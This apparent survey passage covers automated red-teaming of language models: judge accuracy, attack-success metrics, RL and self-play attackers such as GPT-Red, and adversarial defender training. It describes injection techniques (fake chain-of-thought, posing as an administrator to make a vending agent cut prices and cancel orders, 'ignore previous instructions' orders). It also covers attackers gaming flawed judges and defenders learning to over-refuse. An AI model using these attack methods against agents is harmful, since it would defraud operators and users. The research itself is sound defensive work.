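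Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on some unusual replies. GPTFuzzer's classifier was right on 69% of replies that opened with a refusal and then complied, but on only 35% of harmful replies that answered a different request. HarmBench's classifier scored above 93% on both.

When a general chat model is used as the judge, the results depend heavily on the model chosen. Gao gave three small open models the same short instructions and 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. One flagged 65% of the harmful replies, another 17% and the third 6%, so the same attack could look ten times as successful with one judge as with another. Gao didn't tune the instructions, which may explain some of the misses. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) ran StrongREJECT's rubric on three open models and found that the rubric's average distance from the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1,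 ranged from 0.24 to 0.39. Newer specialised judges also disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent ones gave ASRs that differed by about 30% for the same two defenders.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that judges based on language models systematically overrate the harmfulness of replies that agree to help but contain nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such replies as harmless. ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures that compare the wording of a reply with that of a reference answer, ranked harmful replies above harmless ones more reliably than these judges did.

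*GuidedBench* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Two experts labelled 700 replies drawn at random from a larger test and agreed on 93% of them. Labels from three large language models matched the experts' labels on 89% to 97% of the replies.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic results, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was least accurate, at 45%, on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests, and most accurate, at 58%, on a larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold for labelling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem.

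GuidedBench sampled from all the replies in its test, whereas Schwinn and colleagues' labellers saw only replies that a version of StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so Schwinn and colleagues' figures understate how accurate judges are on all replies. But their sample is more relevant to a red-teaming loop, because a fuzzer also keeps only the replies its judge has flagged.

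### What judging errors do to the loop

Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. The judge catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It adds 95 real attacks and 495 false ones to the training data, so only 16% of the attacks there are real. The judge is right 95% of the time, but failures outnumber successes 99 to 1, so it flags more failures than successes.

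A judge that caught every successful attack would raise the share of flagged attacks that are real to only 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 66%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to choose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as its judge. Llama Guard agreed with experts on about 80% of 100 test cases, compared with 88% for GPT-4, but it had the lowest false-positive rate of the judges tested.

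The made-up figure of 16% isn't far from what Schwinn and colleagues observed. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round.)

A false positive misleads the search and also harms training, because the developer trains the defender to change a reply that was already acceptable. If the prompt was an odd but harmless piece of fiction, the defender learns to over-refuse by rejecting odd fiction.

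Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% in Gao's test, so a reported ASR of 60% would become about 50%. But precision depends on how common successes are, and about 45% of the replies in that test were harmful. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. If only 100 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the same rate would reduce precision to about 6%. The real figure would probably be higher, because most failed attacks end in a refusal that is easy to recognise. Still, a developer needs to measure precision on its own loop's output rather than take it from a benchmark.

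A second judge could recheck everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, about 90 real attacks and 25 false ones would remain, and 78% of the training data would be right. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second judge from a different base model, and it misclassified 26 of the 41 replies that their main judge got wrong. In Schwinn and colleagues' data, one judge was right on 54% of all replies but on only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged.

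### Attackers that exploit the judge

The judge's verdict determines a search program's reward, whether or not the reply is harmful. If the judge misclassifies confident but empty answers as compliance, the search keeps the attacks that draw such answers and produces more like them. Reinforcement learning can push an attacker model toward the same attacks, since it strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward.

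Even simple repetition can exploit a judge's errors. Best-of-N, one of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tested, makes small random changes to the spelling of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. With so many replies, the judge is likely to wrongly flag at least one harmless reply as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards. They advise collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also tracked several attacks during the search and found no consistent rise in human ratings of harmfulness.

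One precaution is to use different judges to guide the search and to produce the final score. Mazeika and colleagues built their second judge for this purpose and forbid attackers to optimise against the main one. They point out that PAIR and TAP used a single judge for both. However, the second judge also made 26 of the main judge's 41 errors, so an attack that exploits one judge may well exploit the other.

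Programmatic checks have loopholes too. In the PIN task, an attacker could ask the defender to repeat a list of all 10,000 four-digit numbers. The reply would contain the PIN, so the check would count a success even though the defender had revealed nothing. Validity filters discard such cases before they earn a reward. A filter might reject any attack that already contains the secret, or any mutation that turns a harmful request into a harmless one. GPT-Red's training includes validity rules. Filters stop only the loopholes someone has foreseen, so people still need to read a sample of the attacks scored as successes.

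### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect judge, the same attacks can produce very different success rates depending on how successes are counted, and any of these rates could appear in a paper as the attack success rate. In Yu and colleagues' test of their 77 original templates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 1.25% of all attempts succeeded. But the best template succeeded on 20% of the questions, the best five together succeeded on 47%, and at least one of the 77 succeeded on 54%.

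ASR per attempt suits a comparison between two models under the same attack. Wallace and colleagues report this kind of average for GPT-5.6. ASR within *k* attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 1 in 2,000, an attack looks negligible, but a thousand attempts would succeed 39% of the time.

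Attempts are often not independent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the formula predicts that 77 attempts at 1.25% each would succeed on 62% of the questions, but the true figure was 54%. Some questions are harder than others, and whenever difficulty varies, putting the average rate into the formula gives too high a result. In an extreme case, a model might comply 10% of the time with ten requests out of a hundred and never with the other ninety. Its average ASR per attempt would be 1%, so the formula would predict 63% within a hundred attempts, but the attacker could never succeed on more than 10% of the requests.

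The formula can also give too low a result, because most fuzzers learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. By contrast, if the defending model always picks its most probable next token, as Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark requires, repeating a prompt is pointless because the reply will be the same every time.

False positives also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, 1,000 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful reply will still produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

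Shi and colleagues measure how well a single attack text works across many conversations, because an attacker who plants an instruction in an email doesn't know what the user has been discussing and may want to send the same email to thousands of people. They optimise the text on a set of invented conversations and report the share of 500 new conversations in which it extracts the private data. They generate fewer than 20 such texts per attack and report the best. Since they pick the best on the same 500 conversations, the figure slightly overstates the success of an attacker who has to choose a text in advance.

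Mazeika and colleagues found that a seemingly minor setting, the length of the reply, could by itself change an attack success rate based on string matching by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their results aren't comparable. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens.

### Easier and harder tests

A low ASR means little unless one knows how the test attacks relate to those used in training. For an email assistant trained on planted instructions, the tests might run from easiest to hardest as follows:

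| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Same distribution | New instructions from the same attacker model, planted in similar inboxes |
| Held-out attack type | Training used fake system notices, and the test uses instructions in another language |
| Held-out domain | Training used email, and the test plants instructions in a code repository |
| Adaptive search | A program with a query budget looks for attacks that work on the finished model |

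The order is only a rule of thumb, since a clumsy attack in a new domain can be easier to resist than a good one in a familiar domain. It's also easy to mistake one level for another. Shi and colleagues' 500 test conversations are new to the attacker, but have the same system instructions and user query as the conversations used to develop the attack. Success on them is evidence that an attack works across users, but little evidence that it works with other tools or tasks. Wallace and colleagues track GPT-5.6 on tests inside and outside the training distribution.

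HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 requests for testing, and many of its attack methods search for new prompts against each model. This is a harder test than replaying a list of old prompts, but the methods are public, so a developer can train against them. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, adversarially trained a model against one attack, and it improved less against attacks unlike that one.

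Adaptive search is the most demanding of these tests, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a developer needs to report both along with the attack success rate (ASR).

A red-teaming loop also produces a growing list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Running this list on each new version is a regression test. The test takes few resources and shows whether later training has undone an earlier repair, but it exaggerates progress because every attack on the list is there because it worked at least once, perhaps by luck. Suppose each attack works 30% of the time. The old model's ASR on the list is 100% by construction, but a second run on the same model would give about 30%. The developer therefore has to rerun the list on the old model before crediting the new one with any improvement.

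Rerunning a list of old attacks doesn't help if the new model has learned to resist only those attacks. The updated ChatGPT in Yu and colleagues' example would have passed a regression test containing the old template, even though a slightly longer version of the template still worked. To find out whether a new model is harder to attack, a developer can run a fresh search against both the old and new models with the same budget and compare how many attacks each search finds.

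## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning and self-play

A fuzzer stores what it learns in its pool of prompts, and its mutators usually work the same way after 50,000 queries as they did at the start. When the defender or the task changes, it has to search again from its old prompts. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning writes an attack, a judge scores it, and training updates the model's weights to make successful attacks more likely. In principle, the model can learn how to attack as well as which prompts have worked. This matters most for prompt injections, because an instruction hidden in a calendar entry or a code file has to suit the surrounding text, and a fixed template will suit few such places.

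### Rewarding success alone

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here π is the attacker, *y* is the defender's reply to the attacker's prompt, and *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for that reply. The second term measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting model, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could lead to gibberish that happens to score well.

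This objective does not reward variety. If two attacks each succeed 90% of the time, an attacker that always uses the first gets as much reward as one that alternates between them. Training reinforces whatever the attacker has just tried successfully, so the attack it happens to write more often early on gets reinforced more often, and soon it writes little else. Perez and colleagues' attacker, which repeatedly asked about being invisible, is an example.

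The simplest remedies help only a little. A larger β keeps the attacker closer to the original model, which makes its prompts more varied but less successful. A higher sampling temperature makes each word choice more random, but the attacker can still choose at random among the same few attacks. When Hong and colleagues tried this, the attacks were much less varied than with their own method.

### Curiosity rewards

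Hong and colleagues reward the attacker model directly for novelty. They compare each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker has written so far in training, using both the word sequences they share and the distance between vectors that represent their meaning. The less a prompt resembles the earlier ones, the higher the reward. Repeating a successful attack therefore lowers its reward, until a new attack scores higher. The attacker also gets a bonus for randomness in its choice of words.

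The attacker in these experiments was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which is very small by 2024 standards. When trained with the novelty rewards, it drew at least as many toxic replies as with ordinary reinforcement learning, using more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helped because successful prompts were harder to find for these two models.

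They also ran the attacker against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given no toxic replies in its developer's test, and found 196 prompts that a classifier scored as successes. The printed examples are less convincing than that count suggests. In one, the attacker asks about becoming a doctor, and the model replies that the user is a language model and can't become one. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic, though it is only confused. A reward for novelty may make such errors more common, because it encourages the attacker to find any new kind of prompt that scores well, including kinds that the classifier scores wrongly.

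The novelty rewards also need careful weighting, because if they are too large, training does little to make the attacks succeed. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding prompts for differing in meaning from past ones increases diversity at first but works less well as training continues.

### Generated goals and repeated attempts

According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Its researchers Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They used one model to generate varied goals and trained another to achieve them.

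Language models are good at producing long lists of varied goals. Given a few examples, GPT-4 Turbo wrote hundreds more, each with its own criterion for success. If the goal is to persuade the user to exercise daily, for example, the criterion is a yes-or-no question about whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker's reward is the probability that a judge model, given the reply, assigns to "yes".

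An attacker given varied goals may still use the same method for all of them, such as requesting a satirical newspaper column every time and changing only the subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore give the attacker several attempts at each goal, five in training, and show it what it has already tried. From the second attempt on, its reward depends partly on how much the new attack differs from the most similar earlier one.

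To measure differences in method rather than subject, they convert the attacks and the goals into vectors. They find the directions in which the goals vary, remove those directions from each attack's vector, and compare what is left. Two satirical columns on different crimes should then look alike. The full reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

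The second factor applies only to the first attempt and rewards staying close to a sample attack for the assigned goal. The last factor favours short attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look diverse by adding irrelevant text. Because the factors are multiplied, a very novel attack that fails gets almost no reward. If they were added, the attacker could do well on one factor and neglect the rest.

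The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo and tested them on 654 new requests, with ten attempts at each. In the table, success is the share of attempts that produced a reply flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier, and a higher diversity score means the attacks resemble one another less.

| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
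| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for diversity of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The second row shows the collapse. The new methods recover about half of the lost diversity, or more for style, but their attacks succeed somewhat less often. The comparison with curiosity rewards is less certain because three training runs with that method gave very different success rates. The diversity scores also use largely the same measure that the new methods were trained to increase, although the researchers read the attacks and their impressions broadly agreed with the scores.

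The jailbreaks often missed their assigned goals. The reward for success averaged the goal's own criterion with a general moderation score, and the attackers mostly learned to do well on the moderation score. Only 3% of the attempts by the two multi-attempt attackers met the goals' own criteria. Prompt injections didn't have this problem because their success was measured only by the goal's criterion. Attackers trained to plant instructions in web pages succeeded in 32% to 42% of attempts when they planted them in the results of function calls instead, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker. Their attacks were almost as diverse as the untrained attacker's.

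### Training the defender at the same time

A fixed defender limits what an attacker can learn, because the attacker can keep exploiting the same weaknesses. If the defender also learns, repeating an attack stops working. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the attacker and training the defender. In each round, the attacker writes prompts, a classifier labels the replies, and both models train on the results. After three rounds, the researchers tested every generation of attacker against every generation of defender. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

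| | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds, the final attacker beat the final defender more often than the original attacker had beaten the original defender. The defender had improved a great deal, but the attacker had improved more. Anyone testing the final defender with only the original attacker would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

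### Self-play as a two-player game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that updates attacker and defender continuously instead of in rounds. One model plays both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker rewrites a seed request, and the defender sees and answers only the rewritten version. Both can reason privately before they write.

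Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful requests, and half are harmless ones that resemble them. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless partner asks for one that reads public government files. The attacker disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious, so it can win either by getting harmful content or by provoking an unnecessary refusal. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

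A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses points for the harmlessness of its reply and for refusing when it should. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's points | Attacker's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful content | −2 | +2 |
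| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. Liu and colleagues write the idealised game as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(a, y)\right]$$

where the attacker π_A writes the prompt *a*, the defender π_D gives the reply *y*, and *r* is the defender's reward. They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has a reward of at least zero. They count such a reply as safe.

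They assume that a refusal always earns exactly zero, which makes the argument short. At equilibrium, the defender's average reward can't be negative, because the defender could then gain by refusing everything. If some prompt drew replies with a negative average reward, the attacker could gain by sending it every time, driving the defender's average below zero. No such gain is possible at equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

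Like the min-max formula for adversarial training, the theorem covers attacks that nobody has tried, but it relies on the judge. If the judge scores a dangerous reply as harmless, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium. And if the defender's replies vary from one run to the next, only their average reward has to be non-negative, so several good replies could offset an occasional harmful one. The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. The defender earns points for refusing a harmful request, where the theorem assumes zero, and the attacker earns extra points for keeping the intent of its seed, with no matching loss for the defender.

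Training may also never reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but two players who always choose the best answer to the opponent's last move keep cycling through the moves instead. Similarly, a defender could learn to resist role-play, lose some of its resistance to translated requests because the attacker has stopped sending them, and have to relearn it later. Training can also stall at a point that only looks like an equilibrium, because a prompt that would beat the defender exists but the attacker hasn't found it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and use the theorem as a reason to train both players rather than as a claim about the finished model.

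Their experiments do show that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacks more varied. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 known ones. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to those the attacker rarely uses, rose from 1.9 to 4.6, still a small part of the 35.

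The defenders improved too. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, either by self-play or on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds, the ASR per prompt was 74% before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. On a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, the ASR was about 10% with either method. Self-play halved the success rate of PAIR, which refines its prompts against the defender, from 22% to 11%. But X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of its test cases, down from 76%. This gain may have been so small because Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only single prompts.

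Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks because the attacker had to write new prompts throughout. On the Llama models, it also made the defender somewhat less likely to answer harmless requests that looked suspicious.

### GPT-Red's threat model

GPT-Red applies self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI described the model in July 2026 and trained it mainly to find prompt injections against AI agents. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They call this training run the largest ever documented for safety.

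For indirect injections, GPT-Red may change a single tool response, or a few files without special privileges, during the defender's task. If the defender is searching the web, for instance, GPT-Red can replace one search result. It can't change the search tool or a file of the user's standing instructions. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack.

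GPT-Red is also allowed to query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did after processing the attack, and often receives the probability the defender assigned to each token. Wallace and colleagues designed these rules to represent a realistic attacker, but outsiders would rarely get that much information about a commercial model. The extra access helps a developer find weaknesses before outside attackers do.

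### Querying the defender

GPT-Red writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file's location to a tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen point and runs the defender. The tool returns the defender's actions, the token probabilities and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that generates and tests many versions at once. In one task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups to narrow them down.

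Wallace and colleagues tested, separately from training, how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's replies. They had a model without refusal training write attacks meant to make a defender break a higher-priority instruction. In one condition, the model wrote each attack independently, and in the other it could learn from the defender's earlier replies. With the same number of queries, the attacks succeeded in a larger share of test cases when the model could learn from the replies, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

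### The training algorithm

GPT-Red's training repeats seven steps:

1. Pick a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender until it submits a final attack. Discard the defender's runs on the drafts.
4. Check whether the attack is valid. If it isn't, the reward is zero.
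5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from there.
6. Reward the attacker for achieving its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Step 4 stops GPT-Red from earning rewards for attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Programs and judge models check, for example, that a false tool response has the right format and isn't too long. An attack image that replaces a document must still contain the facts the user needs. For jailbreaks, the checks reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation, as well as conversations that no plausible user would have.

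The checks don't remove every loophole. In one example from OpenAI's trained attackers, a system message bans symbols and emojis, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the reply counts the Chinese characters as a violation, although the person who wrote the rule presumably didn't mean to ban them. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit this kind of ambiguity.

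Under step 6, both players lose if the defender ignores the injected instruction but also abandons the user's task. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. Without this rule, a defender could win by ignoring all its email, because it would then resist every attack in the inbox.

The tasks come largely from OpenAI's ordinary training data. The researchers take a task in which a model browses the web, reads email, calls functions or edits code, and choose a point at which the attacker may interfere. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its training, it can choose points of attack in those too.

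### What self-play added

In a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, Wallace and colleagues compared three ways to produce attacks for training a defender. The first used a frozen attacker, a prompted model that didn't learn. The second gave the frozen attacker query access to refine its attacks. The third trained the attacker through self-play. On held-out tests, the defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

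During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Early on, the attacker used blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, but it later found more elaborate attacks, including the "fake chain-of-thought", in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender may then mistake the attacker's plan for its own and carry it out.

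Wallace and colleagues tested attackers and defenders saved at different points in training and found that later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all defenders, old and new. Diao and colleagues' results show the same pattern. If the two models had been cycling through the same strategies, later attackers would have lost some of their ability to beat earlier defenders. The results are therefore good evidence that the attackers accumulated skills, though they don't show that training was close to an equilibrium.

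In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, an attacker trained by self-play against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. The researchers therefore introduced a population of defenders, including some that were especially resistant to particular kinds of attack. Relying on a single strategy then fails against part of the population, so the attacker does better if it first identifies each defender's weaknesses.

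To test this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had adapted to each defender. The test is less informative about how varied the attacks on any one defender were. Liu and colleagues used only one defender and still avoided a complete collapse, perhaps because their attacker had to preserve the intent of a different seed each time.

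### How well GPT-Red attacks

The main test used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Much of this difference may come from being able to test attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack with no access to the defender, and did far better once it could query the defender. Training improved results further. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, and tended to use more of them. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. The competition fixed the scenarios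 in advance, and people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

Two other tests were closer to real use. One targeted an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red used false metadata to pose as a trusted administrator.

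In the other test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent three times in each of ten new scenarios, and could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

All of these results concern prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks. Its success at injecting instructions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would get a model to give dangerous advice, particularly over a long conversation.

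### Trained attackers and fuzzers compared

GPTFuzzer needs only the defender's replies, so anyone with an account can run it. Training GPT-Red also required detailed records of what the defenders did and the ability to train them at the same time. For commercial models, only the developer can do this. The finished attacker can work with less, as the vending machine shows, but OpenAI keeps it internal so that outsiders can't use it.

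The costs also fall at different times. GPTFuzzer needs no training apart from its small judge, but every new search costs a few cents per question. Most of GPT-Red's cost comes before its first useful attack, so it suits a company that needs many attacks in many settings and can reuse the attacker on later models. Hong and colleagues' tiny attacker shows that trained attackers don't have to be expensive, although its targets were far easier to attack.

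Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier search methods, including GPTFuzzer, have difficulty transferring to new models or settings. For new models, this is too harsh on GPTFuzzer, whose best templates worked on several chatbots it hadn't searched against. But its templates are all meant for harmful questions in a chat window and would be of little use in a new setting such as a calendar entry. GPT-Red's individual attacks sometimes transfer as well. Attacks from its training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models that it hadn't trained against. GPT-Red's ability to study an unfamiliar system and write a new attack transfers more widely.

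Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people, with GPT-5.5 and with simpler uses of a prompted model, but didn't compare it with a fuzzer on the same tasks. They describe the two approaches as complementary. On jailbreaks, for example, RedDarwin's evolved programs worked well, whereas GPT-Red has had less training.

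## How discovered attacks are used in training

To train on successful attacks, the developer also needs good replies for the defender to copy or a way to score the defender's own replies. Training then has to change how the defender handles attacks without changing its other behaviour, and many methods do this less well than their headline figures suggest.

### Fine-tuning over several rounds

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs each attack *a* with a good reply *y* and trains the defender to minimise

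$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid a)$$

which makes the good reply more probable. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, did this over four rounds at Meta. Their attacker and defender both started from a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, which they had taught to follow instructions with fewer than 4,000 examples. They prepared the attacker with about 1,700 attack prompts written by people. Each round then ran as follows:

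1. Show the attacker a prompt that worked in the previous round and have it write similar ones.
2. Have the defender answer them.
3. Score each answer with two reward models (models trained to predict human preferences), one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is low, add the prompt to the attacker's training data.
5. If both scores are high, add the prompt and the answer to the defender's training data.
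6. Fine-tune both models.

Under step 5, the defender learns from its own good answers to prompts similar to the successful attacks. It can't learn directly from a successful attack because it gave no good answer to copy. Ge and colleagues got good answers to more prompts in two ways. In the first round, they also had the defender answer with a safety instruction in front of the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one that passed.

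Filtering by helpfulness keeps many flat refusals out of the training data. When the defender declined to write a tweet stereotyping the residents of San Francisco, its answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was excluded. An answer to a question about avoiding taxes, which warned that evasion is illegal and explained legal deductions, scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it was included. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best.

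The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same writers | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

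The same reward model had selected the training data, so these figures probably overstate the defender's improvement. On the first set, the unsafe rate fell by 85% according to the reward model, but by only 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human labellers. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds on the researchers' own test and hardly changed on a public one. Both helpfulness results are reward model scores, not counts of refusals.

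Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still worked, too few to provide enough useful training data. They suggested bringing in human red-teamers or other kinds of attack at that point. Any loop with a single attacker may run into the same problem, since each improvement in the defender makes the next training example harder to find.

These results are dated, but later work still alternates between attacker and defender. Diao and colleagues' SEAS and Liu and colleagues' self-play both build on this approach, and *MTSA* (2025) extends it to attacks over several turns of conversation. Google DeepMind also fine-tunes Gemini on attacks from its own loop.

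### Attacks that change during training

Within each round of MART, the attacks stay fixed while the defender trains on them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to keep the attacks up to date at every training step with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which they published with HarmBench in 2024. R2D2 trains against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, to the end of a request. GCG repeatedly swaps tokens in this string, guided by the model's gradients, to make the model more likely to begin its response with a chosen harmful opening.

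GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to generate attacks from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each step, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG updates against the current defender, and trains the defender on the results. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps so the attacks don't all become alike. A run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100 processors.

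The defender minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = -\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t \mid x)\bigr) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here *x* is the attacked prompt, *t* is the harmful opening that GCG aims for, and *r* is a fixed refusal. The first part pushes the defender away from the harmful opening, the second pushes it towards the refusal, and the third is the usual fine-tuning loss on ordinary conversations.

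Mazeika and colleagues compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, an open model built on the same base model but without safety training. The table shows the share of HarmBench test prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
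| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 nearly eliminated the attack it had trained on and did well against some others, but it hardly helped against PAIR and TAP, which produce fluent prompts. Ge and colleagues had seen something similar in a smaller test. GCG was one of the two most effective attacks in their first round, but it lost its effectiveness as soon as the defender trained on it, and that training did little to make the defender safer against prompts in ordinary language. They thought GCG's ungrammatical endings were too easy to recognise.

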